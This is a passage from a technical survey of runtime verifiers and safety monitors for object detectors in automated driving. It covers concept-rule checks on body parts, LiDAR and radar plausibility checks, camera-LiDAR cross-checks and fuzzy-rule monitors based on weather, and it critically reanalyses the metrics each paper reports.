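To keep a single noisy pixel from stopping a car, the verifier averages the alarm scores in every window of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the height of a head in the test images, and uses the highest average as the image's score. One pixel with an alarm score of 0.81 adds less than 0.001 to a window's average. If 700 of the 1,089 pixels have that score, they raise the average to 0.52, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Since the pixel scores remain available, a car could also ignore alarms in parts of the image far from its path.

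The fixed window is poorly suited to distant pedestrians, since an arm 5 pixels wide and 30 long covers only 14% of it. The tests cannot fully expose this weakness because they use the same window to decide which images are faulty. An image counts as faulty only if at least half of the pixels in some window belong to a person the detector failed to cover, so a lone missed pedestrian less than about 17 pixels wide does not count as an error.

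### Results on Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the verifier on COCO images with two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. The table compares ordinary logic with the two fuzzy logics they used in these tests. F1 combines the precision and recall of the alarms into one number between 0 and 1. The "best F1" is the score at the alarm threshold that worked best on the test images.

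| Detector and logic | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ordinary | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 |
| Mask R-CNN, product, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 |
| EfficientDet, ordinary | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 |
| EfficientDet, product, calibrated | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 |
| EfficientDet, Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 |

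Fuzzy logic helps considerably at the default threshold, but most of the advantage disappears once engineers tune the threshold on labelled images. Calibration helps even less. For EfficientDet with product logic, it raises the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696, and for Mask R-CNN it makes no difference.

An AUROC of 0.63 or 0.70 is not far above guessing, and the F1 scores for EfficientDet look better than they are. Schwalbe and colleagues report that 27.7% of images are faulty, which fits their scores for Mask R-CNN, but their scores for EfficientDet imply about 58%. At those rates, a monitor that flagged every image would reach an F1 of about 0.43 for Mask R-CNN and 0.74 for EfficientDet, almost as good as the tuned verifier.

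The same caution applies to one of the two operating points that Schwalbe and colleagues highlight for EfficientDet, a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60. Of 1,000 images, about 580 would be faulty. The verifier would flag about 570 of them, but also up to 380 of the 420 sound ones. The other operating point is more useful. With a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.1, the verifier would flag about 58 faulty images and only about three sound ones. It would miss about nine faults in ten, but a car could take its alarms seriously. Mask R-CNN offers no comparable setting, since the verifier reached only 0.49 even on a score that strongly favours precision.

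The method was better at locating errors, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85 for both detectors when Schwalbe and colleagues scored single pixels instead of whole images. They also reversed the rule to look for false positives, requiring every detected person to have a body part. The AUROC was then 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and as high as 0.99 for EfficientDet, but the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.12. Under their definition, only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

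They then looked at the images that broke the original rule most severely. Mask R-CNN tended to draw boxes that were too small around people whose visible parts were separated by an object or their own limbs. Keser's crop-based verifier misses such errors, but here the arm outside the box reveals them. Features of people also seemed to be confused with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden by an object, the viewing angle or the edge of the picture. Engineers can act on these findings by adding training images of partly hidden people.

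### Weak probes and built-in assumptions

The probes for small parts are poor. Schwalbe and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and labelled masks across the whole test set, on the same scale as IoU. For Mask R-CNN, the overlap was 0.42 for eyes and about 0.26 for arms and legs, but 0.13 for ankles and 0.12 for wrists. For EfficientDet, it was 0.06 for ankles and 0.07 for wrists. Part of the mismatch comes from the labels, which mark a wrist only roughly, with a disc around the joint. Still, a justification such as "there is a wrist here" deserves much less trust than one about an eye.

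A separately trained part detector seems to work better than the probes. Schwaiger and colleagues ran one alongside a person detector and raised an alarm when a body-part box overlapped no person box. On COCO, this caught 40% to 44% of the images with a missed person at a precision of 0.77 to 0.85. That corresponds to an F1 of about 0.55, compared with 0.47 for the probes on Mask R-CNN, but the comparison is rough because the person detectors and the definitions of an error differ. Schwaiger and colleagues also tried a second person detector in place of the part detector, and it caught only 3% to 20% of the images with a miss. Unlike the probes, the part detector requires running a second full network.

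Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy in the rules could lead to unfair safety guarantees. The reversed rule, for instance, could cast doubt on a correct detection of someone who has lost a limb or whose limbs are hidden by a long coat. The original rule can also raise false alarms. If the billboard showed a person instead of a car, a detector would be right to ignore the photograph, but an arm in the picture would still raise an alarm. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), gives a more tolerant example, in which an eye usually implies a pedestrian or an animal, but this rule needs a detector that also reports animals.

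The thesis also suggests that after an alarm, a car could switch to another way of computing the result, or lower its confidence in the output so that a later component can discard or replace it. Either response must be quick. Schwalbe and colleagues call the extra computation negligible because the detector runs only once and the probes and the rule need a few standard operations. This reasoning is sound, but they report no running time. Enlarging five maps to EfficientDet's input size of 640 by 640 pixels produces about two million values per image, which is modest for a graphics processor.

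### An arm that the detector may not have used

"There is an arm but no person" correctly explains why the verifier raised the alarm, because the formula contains nothing else. It is a weaker explanation of the detector's behavior, because the detector may not have used the information that the probe extracts.

The probe also may not be detecting arms specifically. Schwalbe and colleagues trained each probe only on images that contained the part in question, and COCO labels joints only for people, so the arms in these images always appeared with a person. The probe could lower its training error by responding to shoulders, clothing or skin, which would make it partly a second detector of people. The verifier might then raise a correct alarm but give the wrong reason for it.

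*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for traffic signs. On real roads, octagons, red paint and the word "STOP" nearly always occur together, so a probe cannot learn to tell them apart. The team generated 7,227 artificial signs that freely combine shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow, triangular 100 km/h limit. With these signs, a probe for octagons has to respond to the shape. This would be harder to do for body parts, since it would take convincing images of arms without people.

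### Breaking the rules on purpose

The artificial signs belong to a newer line of work that uses concept rules to attack a network instead of monitoring it. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, often invisibly to people, until the network gives a wrong output. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed to aim such attacks at rules about concepts, for example:

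red ∧ octagonal → stop sign

The symbol ∧ means "and". The attack succeeds if the probes still detect red and octagonal but the network no longer outputs "stop sign". An ordinary attack would also succeed if the network missed the sign because its activations no longer represented red. The rule limits the search to cases where the probes detect the sign's features but the network doesn't report the sign, as with the arm and the unreported pedestrian. Fuzzy logic makes the search practical because an algorithm can calculate how each pixel affects the truth of the rule and change the pixels accordingly.

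Other rules expose errors that an ordinary attack would miss. For the rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", the attack searches for an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign even though the probe no longer detects an octagon. In an ordinary attack, this image would count as a failed attempt because the class has not changed.

Dankworth and Schwalbe offered theory and a plan for experiments, and Dankworth and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits and traffic signs with five kinds of network. In the most telling one, they pasted a small coloured square into each traffic sign image, with a different colour for each class, so that a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs. They retrained the networks on a mixture of normal and attacked images. A vision transformer, one of the larger networks, had an F1 of 0.13 before retraining. Retraining with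 ordinary attacks raised it to 0.926, and retraining with rule-breaking attacks raised it to 0.939. As a control, they also retrained with images altered to obey the rules better, which gave 0.925.

Most of the improvement thus came from training on altered images of any kind, and the rules added about one percentage point. For the other networks, retraining with the rules gained between zero and two points over retraining on ordinary attacks, in some cases less than the variation between training runs. Ordinary retraining also protected better against ordinary attacks. On the traffic signs without coloured squares, the transformer scored 0.87 under attack after ordinary retraining and 0.69 after retraining with the rules. All of this happens before deployment and changes the network, so it is a method of testing and repair, not a post-hoc verifier.

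They warn that a rule of the form "if A then B" holds automatically whenever A is false, which matters directly for monitoring. A network that relies only on the coloured square will never break the stop sign rule if no probe can find an octagon in its activations. Similarly, a pedestrian detector whose activations contain no readable arms would satisfy the body-part rule perfectly. Schwalbe and colleagues had compared their two detectors by how well they satisfied the rules on average, with scores of 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and 0.977 for EfficientDet in calibrated product logic. Rules that hold automatically probably do not explain that difference, since Mask R-CNN also had the better probes, but the score should always be reported with the quality of the probes.

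### Learned rules and noisy concepts

People wrote all of these rules by hand, whereas *Prophecy* (2025) learns its rules from data. It trains decision trees on a network's activations, for example to distinguish correct from incorrect classifications by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Engineers can then apply the rules while the network runs. This method does not need labelled body parts, but its rules are conditions on the values of individual neurons, which a passenger cannot interpret.

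*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a classifier that learns rules over named concepts. Standard verification software can prove properties of these rules, such as that a bird labelled "black wings" is never also labelled "white wings" or classified as "pigeon". Such a proof covers every possible combination of concept scores, whereas Schwalbe's verifier can only check one image at a time. The proof does not cover the step from the image to the scores, so it cannot rule out a probe detecting a black wing where there is only a shadow.

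That step remains the weak point. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) tests concept-based classifiers on logical rules about the objects in COCO photographs, including near misses, which are images that almost satisfy a rule. On most rules, the classifiers did little better than random guessing on near misses. They did best on a rule about empty seats, where it is enough to notice whether a person is present. Giving models object counts from a detector helped little on rules that require counting, because the counts were too noisy.

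## A geometric check against LiDAR and car shapes

A LiDAR can measure whether a supposed car stands on the road, without any trained model of wheels or arms. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) presents a black-box verifier built on such measurements. The verifier runs in parallel with MonoRUn, a detector that estimates 3D boxes from camera images, and checks only cars. A 3D box gives an object's orientation and its position and size in metres, so simple physical knowledge can expose some errors, such as a box that hangs in the air.

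Like Keser's crop classifier, the verifier starts from a box the detector has reported, so it cannot find a car the detector missed. Vivekanandan and colleagues designed it to catch false positives because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind.

### Four energies

The verifier expresses each disagreement between a box and the evidence as an energy, a number that is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. It combines four energies in a weighted sum:

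E = α₀ × E(outline) + α₁ × E(shape) + α₂ × E(height) + α₃ × E(tilt)

The weights α set how much each term counts. A box with an energy above 0.5 counts as a false positive.

The height term is the simplest. If z is the height of the box's centre, h the height of the box and g the height of the road beneath it, then:

E(height) = (z − h/2 − g)²

Suppose a box 1.5 m tall has its centre 1.5 m above the road. Its underside is 0.75 m above the road, so its energy is 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The verifier rejects the box because this exceeds the limit of 0.5, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.71 m. A box with a gap of 0.5 m has an energy of 0.25 and passes.

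The verifier finds the road with RANSAC, which fits planes to small random samples of LiDAR points and keeps the plane that fits the most points. A single plane fits a hilly road poorly. If the road begins to climb at 5% ten metres ahead and the plane follows the flat stretch, a car 30 m away stands 1 m above the plane. Its height energy is then 1, so the verifier would reject a correct box.

The tilt term depends on the angle θ between the box's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the road:

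E(tilt) = (1 − cos θ)²

A tilt of 10° gives an energy of 0.0002, and the energy does not reach 0.5 until the box tilts by about 73°. On its own, the term is high only for extreme orientations, and some of those can be correct. For example, a car lying on its side after a crash would have an energy of 1 if the detector reported its orientation correctly.

The shape term compares the LiDAR points with a 3D model of a car. This model is derived from ShapeNet, a library of computer-drawn 3D shapes, and consists of an average car and five numbers that deform it. It gives the distance from any nearby point to the car's surface. The shape energy is the average squared distance from the LiDAR points inside the box to that surface, with a milder penalty for points far from it so that a few stray measurements do not dominate.

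The average covers only points the LiDAR measured, so a part of the model with no points near it adds nothing to the energy. This is necessary because a LiDAR measures only the side of a car that faces it, but it also means that a flat board of the right size could fit the side of the model fairly well.

For the outline term, Mask R-CNN, a neural network that marks the pixels belonging to each object, produces a mask of the car from the camera image. The verifier draws the outline of its 3D model into the same image and compares it with the mask pixel by pixel. If Mask R-CNN gives a pixel a 90% probability of belonging to the car, the energy is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 when the drawn model covers that pixel and −ln 0.1 = 2.3 when it does not. The term is the average energy over the pixels, and the verifier computes only every 64th pixel to save time. In one example, the term fell from 0.6 to 0.01 as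 the model moved into place.

### Two rounds of fitting

Fitting a car model is slow, so the verifier runs several faster checks first. It processes only boxes up to 30 m ahead or behind and 15 m to either side. It discards boxes with an implausible size or too few LiDAR points and treats a box without a matching Mask R-CNN mask as a false positive. Then it applies the height and tilt checks.

For each remaining box, an optimisation algorithm places the average car where the detector reported one. It then lowers the weighted sum by adjusting twelve numbers: three for position, four for rotation and five for shape. In the first round, the shape term has a weight of 10, height and tilt have 5 each, and the outline has 0.5, so the fit to the LiDAR points matters most.

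One round is not enough because it can miss errors such as a truck detected as a car. The algorithm may be able to shift, tilt and deform the car model until it closely fits part of the truck. The energy would then be low, and the verifier would accept the box.

The second round puts much more weight on the ground terms, which forces the model to stand on the road with its wheels down. Vivekanandan and colleagues list five numbers for the four weights, so the exact setting is uncertain. For a real car, this changes little, because the fitted model already stands on the road. For the truck, it pulls the model away from the LiDAR points, and the shape energy rises. The published pseudocode returns only the shape energy as the final result, so the weighted sum affects the verdict only through the fit.

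### Tests on nuScenes and KITTI

Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 using boxes from nuScenes. They left half of the boxes correct and made the other half false by shifting and rotating them at random. They also lifted some off the ground to imitate an attack on the detector. The chosen threshold removed most of the false boxes.

This was an easy test for the height term because some of the false boxes had the fault it measures. In another illustration, a randomly displaced box has a height energy of 4.81 and a tilt energy of 3.4, which by the formulas above means it is 2.2 m off the road surface and almost upside down. A detector's real mistakes are likely to be subtler, such as a car-sized box on the road around a hedge.

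The second test used MonoRUn's own output on KITTI, in the benchmark's "easy" category. Vivekanandan and colleagues plotted precision against recall and report that the filter greatly improved average precision, which summarises the curve in one number, but they do not give its value. They compared the filtered output with two versions of MonoRUn, one of which was trained with LiDAR data. However, the verifier also uses LiDAR data while the car is driving, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the car shapes and ground rules from that of a second sensor.

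They also report fewer false negatives than MonoRUn alone, which a filter cannot achieve by deleting boxes. Replacing the detector's boxes with the better-placed ones from the fitting could explain the reduction, but they do not describe doing so.

The verifier sometimes rejected real cars. Vivekanandan and colleagues show examples of this but do not count the cases. They attribute the failures to motion artefacts and sensor noise in the LiDAR data. A spinning LiDAR records different parts of a moving car at slightly different times, so the points can form a distorted shape that no car model fits.

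The verifier took an average of 680 ms per object on an Intel Core i7 desktop processor, nearly seven times the interval between images at ten images a second. About 70% of that time went into fitting the shape, and Vivekanandan and colleagues suggest moving the distance calculations to a graphics processor. Even if this reduced the fitting time to zero, about 200 ms per object would remain. Using the energies' exact derivatives, which tell the algorithm how to adjust each number, might also save time. Vivekanandan and colleagues estimated the derivatives numerically, which usually takes at least one extra energy calculation for each of the twelve numbers.

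### A physical mismatch as a reason

"The box floats 0.75 m above the road" is a good justification for a rejection because it is the verifier's actual reason and an investigator can check it against the recorded LiDAR points. "The points do not fit a car" is less informative because it does not indicate what they do fit.

An engineer can learn from these two sentences how far off the box was, in metres, but not why MonoRUn produced it. The height energy would be the same whether the detector misjudged the distance or someone tampered with the image.

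The outline check is also less transparent than the rest because it relies on a second neural network, Mask R-CNN. This network processes the same camera image as MonoRUn, so the two may share errors. A box without a mask counts as false, so an error by Mask R-CNN alone can remove a real car from the detections. Vivekanandan and colleagues used a version trained on Cityscapes, a different set of street images, to show worst-case performance, and they note that it needs retraining for the conditions where the car will drive.

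Mask R-CNN would probably mark the car on the billboard as a car, so the verifier would have to rely on the LiDAR. If the photograph is half life size, a detector that estimates distance from the normal size of a car may place the box about twice as far away as the board. The box would then probably contain few LiDAR points, and the verifier would reject it. A life-size photograph at road level is harder to reject, because the box would coincide with the board and the LiDAR points on its flat surface may match the side of a car.

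### Radar echoes, edges and masks

The radar verifier in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) corrects boxes instead of rejecting them. It starts from a car box that a neural network has estimated from radar data. A physical model calculates the echo that such a car should produce, including which sides face the radar, how strongly they reflect and how the spinning wheels spread the measured speeds. The verifier repeats this for 21 headings, from 10° left to 10° right of the network's estimate, and chooses the one whose predicted echo best matches the measurement.

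In 1,192 test frames, this reduced the average heading error from 3.5° to 2.8° and the share of frames with an error of 5° or more from 23.7% to 15.9%. However, the verifier also turned boxes that already had the correct heading, by an average of 3.35°, so it can make a good estimate worse. It also cannot reject a box, because it always selects the best of the 21 headings. All the data came from one car driving indoors past a stationary radar, and the verifier used the same radar data as the network it was checking. Engert and colleagues do not report its running time.

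Other systems instead use the camera to check another sensor. In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) use radar to find obstacles and then examine the matching region of the camera image. An obstacle counts as confirmed if at least 2.5% of the region's pixels lie on edges. Edge detection takes 0.121 ms per region on a laptop without a graphics processor, but the share of edge pixels is a very thin justification for confirming an obstacle.

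On 317 hand-labelled regions, the edge check confirmed all but one of 159 real obstacles, with a precision of 0.664. In the evening, street lights and reflections added edges, and precision fell to 0.269. Akula and colleagues also tested the complete system on a golf cart. It braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat, but also in all three sessions where the object stood safely beside the cart's path.

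In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) use camera images to check boxes from a LiDAR detector. They use the segmentation model SAM3 to produce a mask for every object in an image that matches a word such as "car". The masks can confirm a box, contradict it or provide no evidence, and the system keeps or lowers the box's confidence accordingly. This raised the detector's mean average precision over ten classes from 0.596 to 0.630, about half the gain from a detector trained to combine both sensors.

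Lowering the confidence is safer than the 2022 rule of rejecting any box without a mask, since SAM3 found a correctly named mask for only 84% of the objects in range. With the prompt "person", SAM3 also marked people on advertising billboards, so Deniz and Koçyiğit switched to "pedestrian". Their segmentation pipeline processed 6,019 sets of six camera images in about an hour on one graphics processor, or roughly 0.6 seconds per set, however many objects it contains. That is too slow for cameras that record ten images a second.

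### When camera and LiDAR disagree

A monitor can also compare the final outputs of two detectors. Aslam and colleagues placed a box with a car poster on it in the path of their test car. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR network found no vehicle. The monitor calculates a safety zone from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. It ignored the conflict until the poster entered this zone, then triggered an emergency stop.

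Stopping was sensible here whichever network was right, because there was a box on the road. But a disagreement between two networks doesn't generally show which one is wrong. Aslam and colleagues' design calls for a majority vote, but their test used only two networks and produced no error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes such a vote among sensor channels, in which the car switches to a fallback trajectory if at least two channels indicate a safety violation. With three channels, one faulty channel can't cause a needless stop or hide an obstacle that the other two detect.

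*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) compares both objects and the relations between them. It builds one graph of the scene from the camera image and another from the LiDAR detections. In one example, an attacker moves a pedestrian farther from the car in the LiDAR results. The pedestrian still lines up with the camera image, so comparing outlines would not reveal the change, but the relations in the two graphs no longer match. A justification based on this mismatch could name the objects whose relation is in doubt.

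Sensors also disagree about real objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. The first two columns of the table show some of their results as percentages of all objects in the class. The last two are calculated from their figures.

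| Object | Found by both | Found by camera only | Camera finds that LiDAR misses | Camera misses that LiDAR finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 52.1 | 5.3 | 9 | 46 |
| Truck | 46.5 | 2.9 | 6 | 48 |
| Pedestrian | 28.4 | 13.7 | 33 | 36 |
| Bicycle | 21.3 | 14.2 | 40 | 29 |
| Traffic cone | 30.2 | 16.8 | 36 | 27 |

A verifier that accepted a camera detection only if the LiDAR detector agreed would reject 9% of the correctly detected cars and a third of the correctly detected pedestrians. A LiDAR check is thus better suited to cars than to pedestrians, and the 2022 results may not hold for smaller road users. The rejection rates would differ for Vivekanandan and colleagues' verifier, which uses the raw LiDAR points and can accept a car that a LiDAR detector misses.

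A verifier that examines only reported boxes cannot catch cars that the camera detector missed. The last column shows that LiDAR could have revealed almost half of them. *Perception Simplex* (2022) addresses missed objects with a LiDAR algorithm that runs beside the neural networks and uses no learning. The algorithm separates points on the ground from points above it, so it can still register a pedestrian the detector missed as an obstacle. In a companion paper, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) established strict bounds on what such an algorithm can detect. Engineers can use these bounds to work out what kind of LiDAR a safety standard requires, which they cannot yet do for a neural network.

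### Errors in the reference sensor

All of these checks depend on a second source of evidence, which can itself be wrong. Glass and other reflective surfaces can make a LiDAR record points where nothing stands. In tests in *Ghost-FWL* (2026), a detector mistook 67.9% of these ghost reflections for pedestrians, and filtering the LiDAR data first reduced this to 1.34%. Phantom points could also make the LiDAR appear to support a false camera detection. Such filtering can be fast. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) removes phantoms caused by roadside mirrors using geometric rules that take an average of 59 ms per scan on an ordinary processor.

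Vivekanandan and colleagues also assume that the camera and LiDAR are accurately synchronised, but the two usually record at different rates. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes an earlier version of Aslam and colleagues' monitor, which deals with this by setting a time limit on the detections it compares.

Misalignment has a similar effect. If a knock turns the LiDAR by 1°, its points shift sideways by about half a metre at 30 m, and correct boxes begin to look implausible. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends comparing sensors to detect such calibration faults, and provides 94 routines for simulating faults in camera, LiDAR and radar data. A verifier that reports a bad detection as the reason for each rejection would be wrong here, although a long run of boxes displaced in the same direction would suggest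 a sensor fault.

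## Fuzzy rules that explain failures by weather and light

The verifiers described so far justify an alarm with evidence about a particular object, such as an arm or a gap beneath a box. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp trained a monitor that uses the weather, type of road, time of day and image quality, rather than evidence about objects, to predict whether a detector is likely to miss something. It justifies an alarm with statements such as "this is a city street at night and the image is very dark".

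On the street with the billboard, such a monitor could warn that the detector is unreliable there after dark, but it could not locate the missed pedestrian. It would also not warn about the photograph of the car, because Salvi and colleagues trained it only on missed objects. The design is post-hoc and black-box, and in operation it is a form of input validation because it does not need the detector's output.

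### Behaviour oracles

Predicting failure from conditions is an older idea. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, built "behaviour oracles", separate neural networks that predict from a camera image how an object detector will perform on it. Because the available street images mostly showed clear weather, Langford added artificial fog, rain, lens flare and raindrops on the lens. Langford then ran the detector on the altered images and sorted the conditions by their effect, for example whether they lowered recall by more than 5%.

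Most random raindrops do no harm, so random sampling produces few failures. Langford instead used an evolutionary search for conditions that look as different as possible but have the same effect on the detector. The search produced equal numbers of harmful and harmless raindrops. Random sampling would have needed over ten times as many raindrops to find a similar number of failures.

The oracle first estimates the conditions, such as the position and size of a raindrop, and then predicts the detector's behaviour from that estimate alone. It resembles a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are weather conditions instead of object parts such as wheels and arms. Both steps are neural networks, and Salvi and colleagues object that behaviour oracles explain one black box with another. They replace the prediction step with rules that people can read.

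### Clouds of similar conditions

Salvi and colleagues describe each training image with eight values. Three are labels for weather, scene and time of day, two indicate whether the image is blurred or low in contrast, and three are numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. Each image is also labeled 1 if the detector missed an object and 0 if it did not.

An algorithm called ALMMo groups similar lists into "data clouds". Each cloud has a prototype, p, which is the average of its members. The degree to which new conditions, o, belong to the cloud is:

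μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here ‖o − p‖ is the distance between the new conditions and the prototype, and σ² is the average squared distance of the cloud's members from the prototype. Suppose brightness were the only condition and a cloud had an average brightness of 20 and a σ of 10. An image with a brightness of 20 would have a membership of 1, one with 30 would have 0.5, and one with 50 would have 0.1.

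Membership therefore fades with distance but never reaches zero. The paper defines a cloud's extent as all conditions with a membership above zero, so by that definition every cloud would cover everything. Presumably each image counts towards the cloud with the nearest prototype. Calculating distances also requires turning labels such as "snowy" into numbers, but Salvi and colleagues don't explain how they did this or whether they rescaled the measurements. Without rescaling, brightness would dominate the distances, since it differs by about 93 between two of their prototypes while clearness differs by only 0.36.

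The monitor learns from one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector will miss something, compares the prediction with what happened and updates a running accuracy score. If the image fits an existing cloud, the algorithm then adjusts that cloud's prototype, width and rule. Otherwise the image becomes the prototype of a new cloud. The algorithm also merges or deletes clouds that contribute little to the predictions. Once the accuracy is acceptable, the system saves its state and notifies a person, who reviews the clouds. Engineers can supply their own prototypes at the start, and they can continue training the existing monitor after retraining the detector.

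### One rule and the limits derived from it

Each cloud has one rule. For one of the two unreliable clouds in the driving study, it has this form:

IF the conditions resemble (clear, city street, night, brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18, clearness 0.12) THEN score = a₀ + a₁o₁ + … + a₈o₈

A score near 1 predicts a miss. The first half of the rule is easy to read, especially since a camera image can illustrate the prototype. The second half is a weighted sum of all eight conditions, and Salvi and colleagues do not publish the weights. "Dark city streets at night are unreliable" therefore simplifies the rule, which may give different scores within the same cloud.

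The study used BDD100K images and a detector from the YOLOv5 family. After removing images with undefined labels, Salvi and colleagues had 6,127 images for training and 2,626 for validation. Training produced ten clouds, eight of them reliable. From these they wrote a statement of the conditions in which a car may use the detector, following ISO 34503, a standard for describing such limits. In plain words, it reads:

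- **Weather:** clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy.
- **Scene:** city street or highway.
- **Time:** day, dawn, dusk or night.
- **First exception:** a city street on a clear night with brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12.
- **Second exception:** a city street on an overcast day with brightness 111.2, contrast 3.284 and clearness 0.48.

A safety engineer can discuss this list with a colleague who knows nothing about neural networks, but each exception is a single point. Read literally, the exceptions would exclude almost no images, since hardly any have a brightness of exactly 18.167. The list omits the width of the cloud, which determines how similar an image must be to count as an exception. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that using one prototype to represent a range of conditions makes the specification uncertain.

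The night-time exception is plausible, since *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) also reports that detection was less stable at night than on clear days or in fog or rain. It is less obvious why an overcast day would be worse than a snowy one. Overcast city scenes in BDD100K may contain more cars that are small or partly hidden, in which case overcast weather would accompany the misses without causing them. Labelling errors could also produce misleading rules. The paper's example of a single missed detection has practically the same three measurements as the night-time prototype, but it is labelled "highway" and "daytime", so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

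### Three factors in a safety case

The clouds also provide numbers for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Salvi and colleagues calculate the detector's miss rate for each cloud and add a margin for sampling error. For example, if the detector missed something in 20% of a cloud's 600 images, a 99% margin would raise the rate to about 24%.

They apply this to a car that approaches a stopped car. The estimated rate of hazardous misses is:

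0.232 misses × 0.0022 encounters × 1.0 crash rate = 0.00051

The first factor combines the miss rates of the eight permitted clouds, weighted by how often each cloud occurs. The second is the number of encounters with a stopped car per image. If there is one stopped car every 500 m and the automated car travels 1.1 m between images (40 km/h at ten images a second), this comes to 0.0022. For the third factor, every miss is assumed to cause a crash. This is deliberately pessimistic, since a collision would take a series of misses.

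The result of 0.00051 looks small because it is a rate per image. A camera that records ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so this rate corresponds to about 18 crashes an hour under the pessimistic assumption. Salvi and colleagues do not claim that this is acceptable. They let the user set the limit and a safety expert judge the remaining risk, and the expert can ask for more training data if the risk is too high. The expert would also have to clarify the first factor, because the table of evidence presents it as the rate of all misses, while the accompanying formula counts only hazardous ones.

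### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To test the rules as a live monitor, Salvi and colleagues used three scores from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplest form, all three are shares of the test images:

- **Safety gain:** the detector is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Residual hazard:** the detector is wrong and the monitor stays silent.
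- **Availability cost:** the detector is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose a detector is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor raises 150 alarms, 50 of them for wrong outputs. The monitor's safety gain is 0.05, its residual hazard 0.15 and its availability cost 0.10. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the detector without a monitor, here 0.20.

In this example, a monitor that always raises an alarm would have a safety gain of 0.20 and an availability cost of 0.80. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes this extreme as safe but poor in performance. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a safety gain of 0 and an availability cost of 0, so a low cost is a merit only if the monitor also catches errors.

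The scores also depend on what counts as a hazard. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. When they counted detection errors, their monitor had a gain of 0.187 and a cost of 0.065. When they counted collisions and the time the car spent stopped, the gain fell to 0.075 and the cost rose to 0.800. The monitor prevented half the accidents, but a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

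### No hazardous misses caught

Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with random alarms and with three standard classifiers trained on the same conditions. They report testing only on images within the permitted conditions, which made up 87% of the validation set. The table shows results for hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in the region directly ahead. The last column and last row are calculated from their figures.

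| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazardous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 5 of 13 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 3 of 13 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 11 of 13 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0 of 13 |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0 of 13 |

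The fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms, none of them for a hazardous miss. Without it, the car would have been just as safe and slightly more available. Yet according to the abstract, it increases safety more than other monitors do, and according to the discussion, it protects the detector against hazardous misses with little loss of availability. The tables show the small loss of availability but no gain in safety.

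The alternatives are hardly usable either. The neural network caught 11 of the 13 hazardous misses, but it raised an alarm in about 77% of all images, so the detector would go unused most of the time.

Gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Judging from the decimals, Salvi and colleagues appear to have divided the same 13 misses by 2,626 images in some rows and by about 2,290 in others. The row for random alarms contains only 10 misses, a discrepancy that remains unexplained. Using one divisor for all the classifiers would not change the fuzzy monitor's rank.

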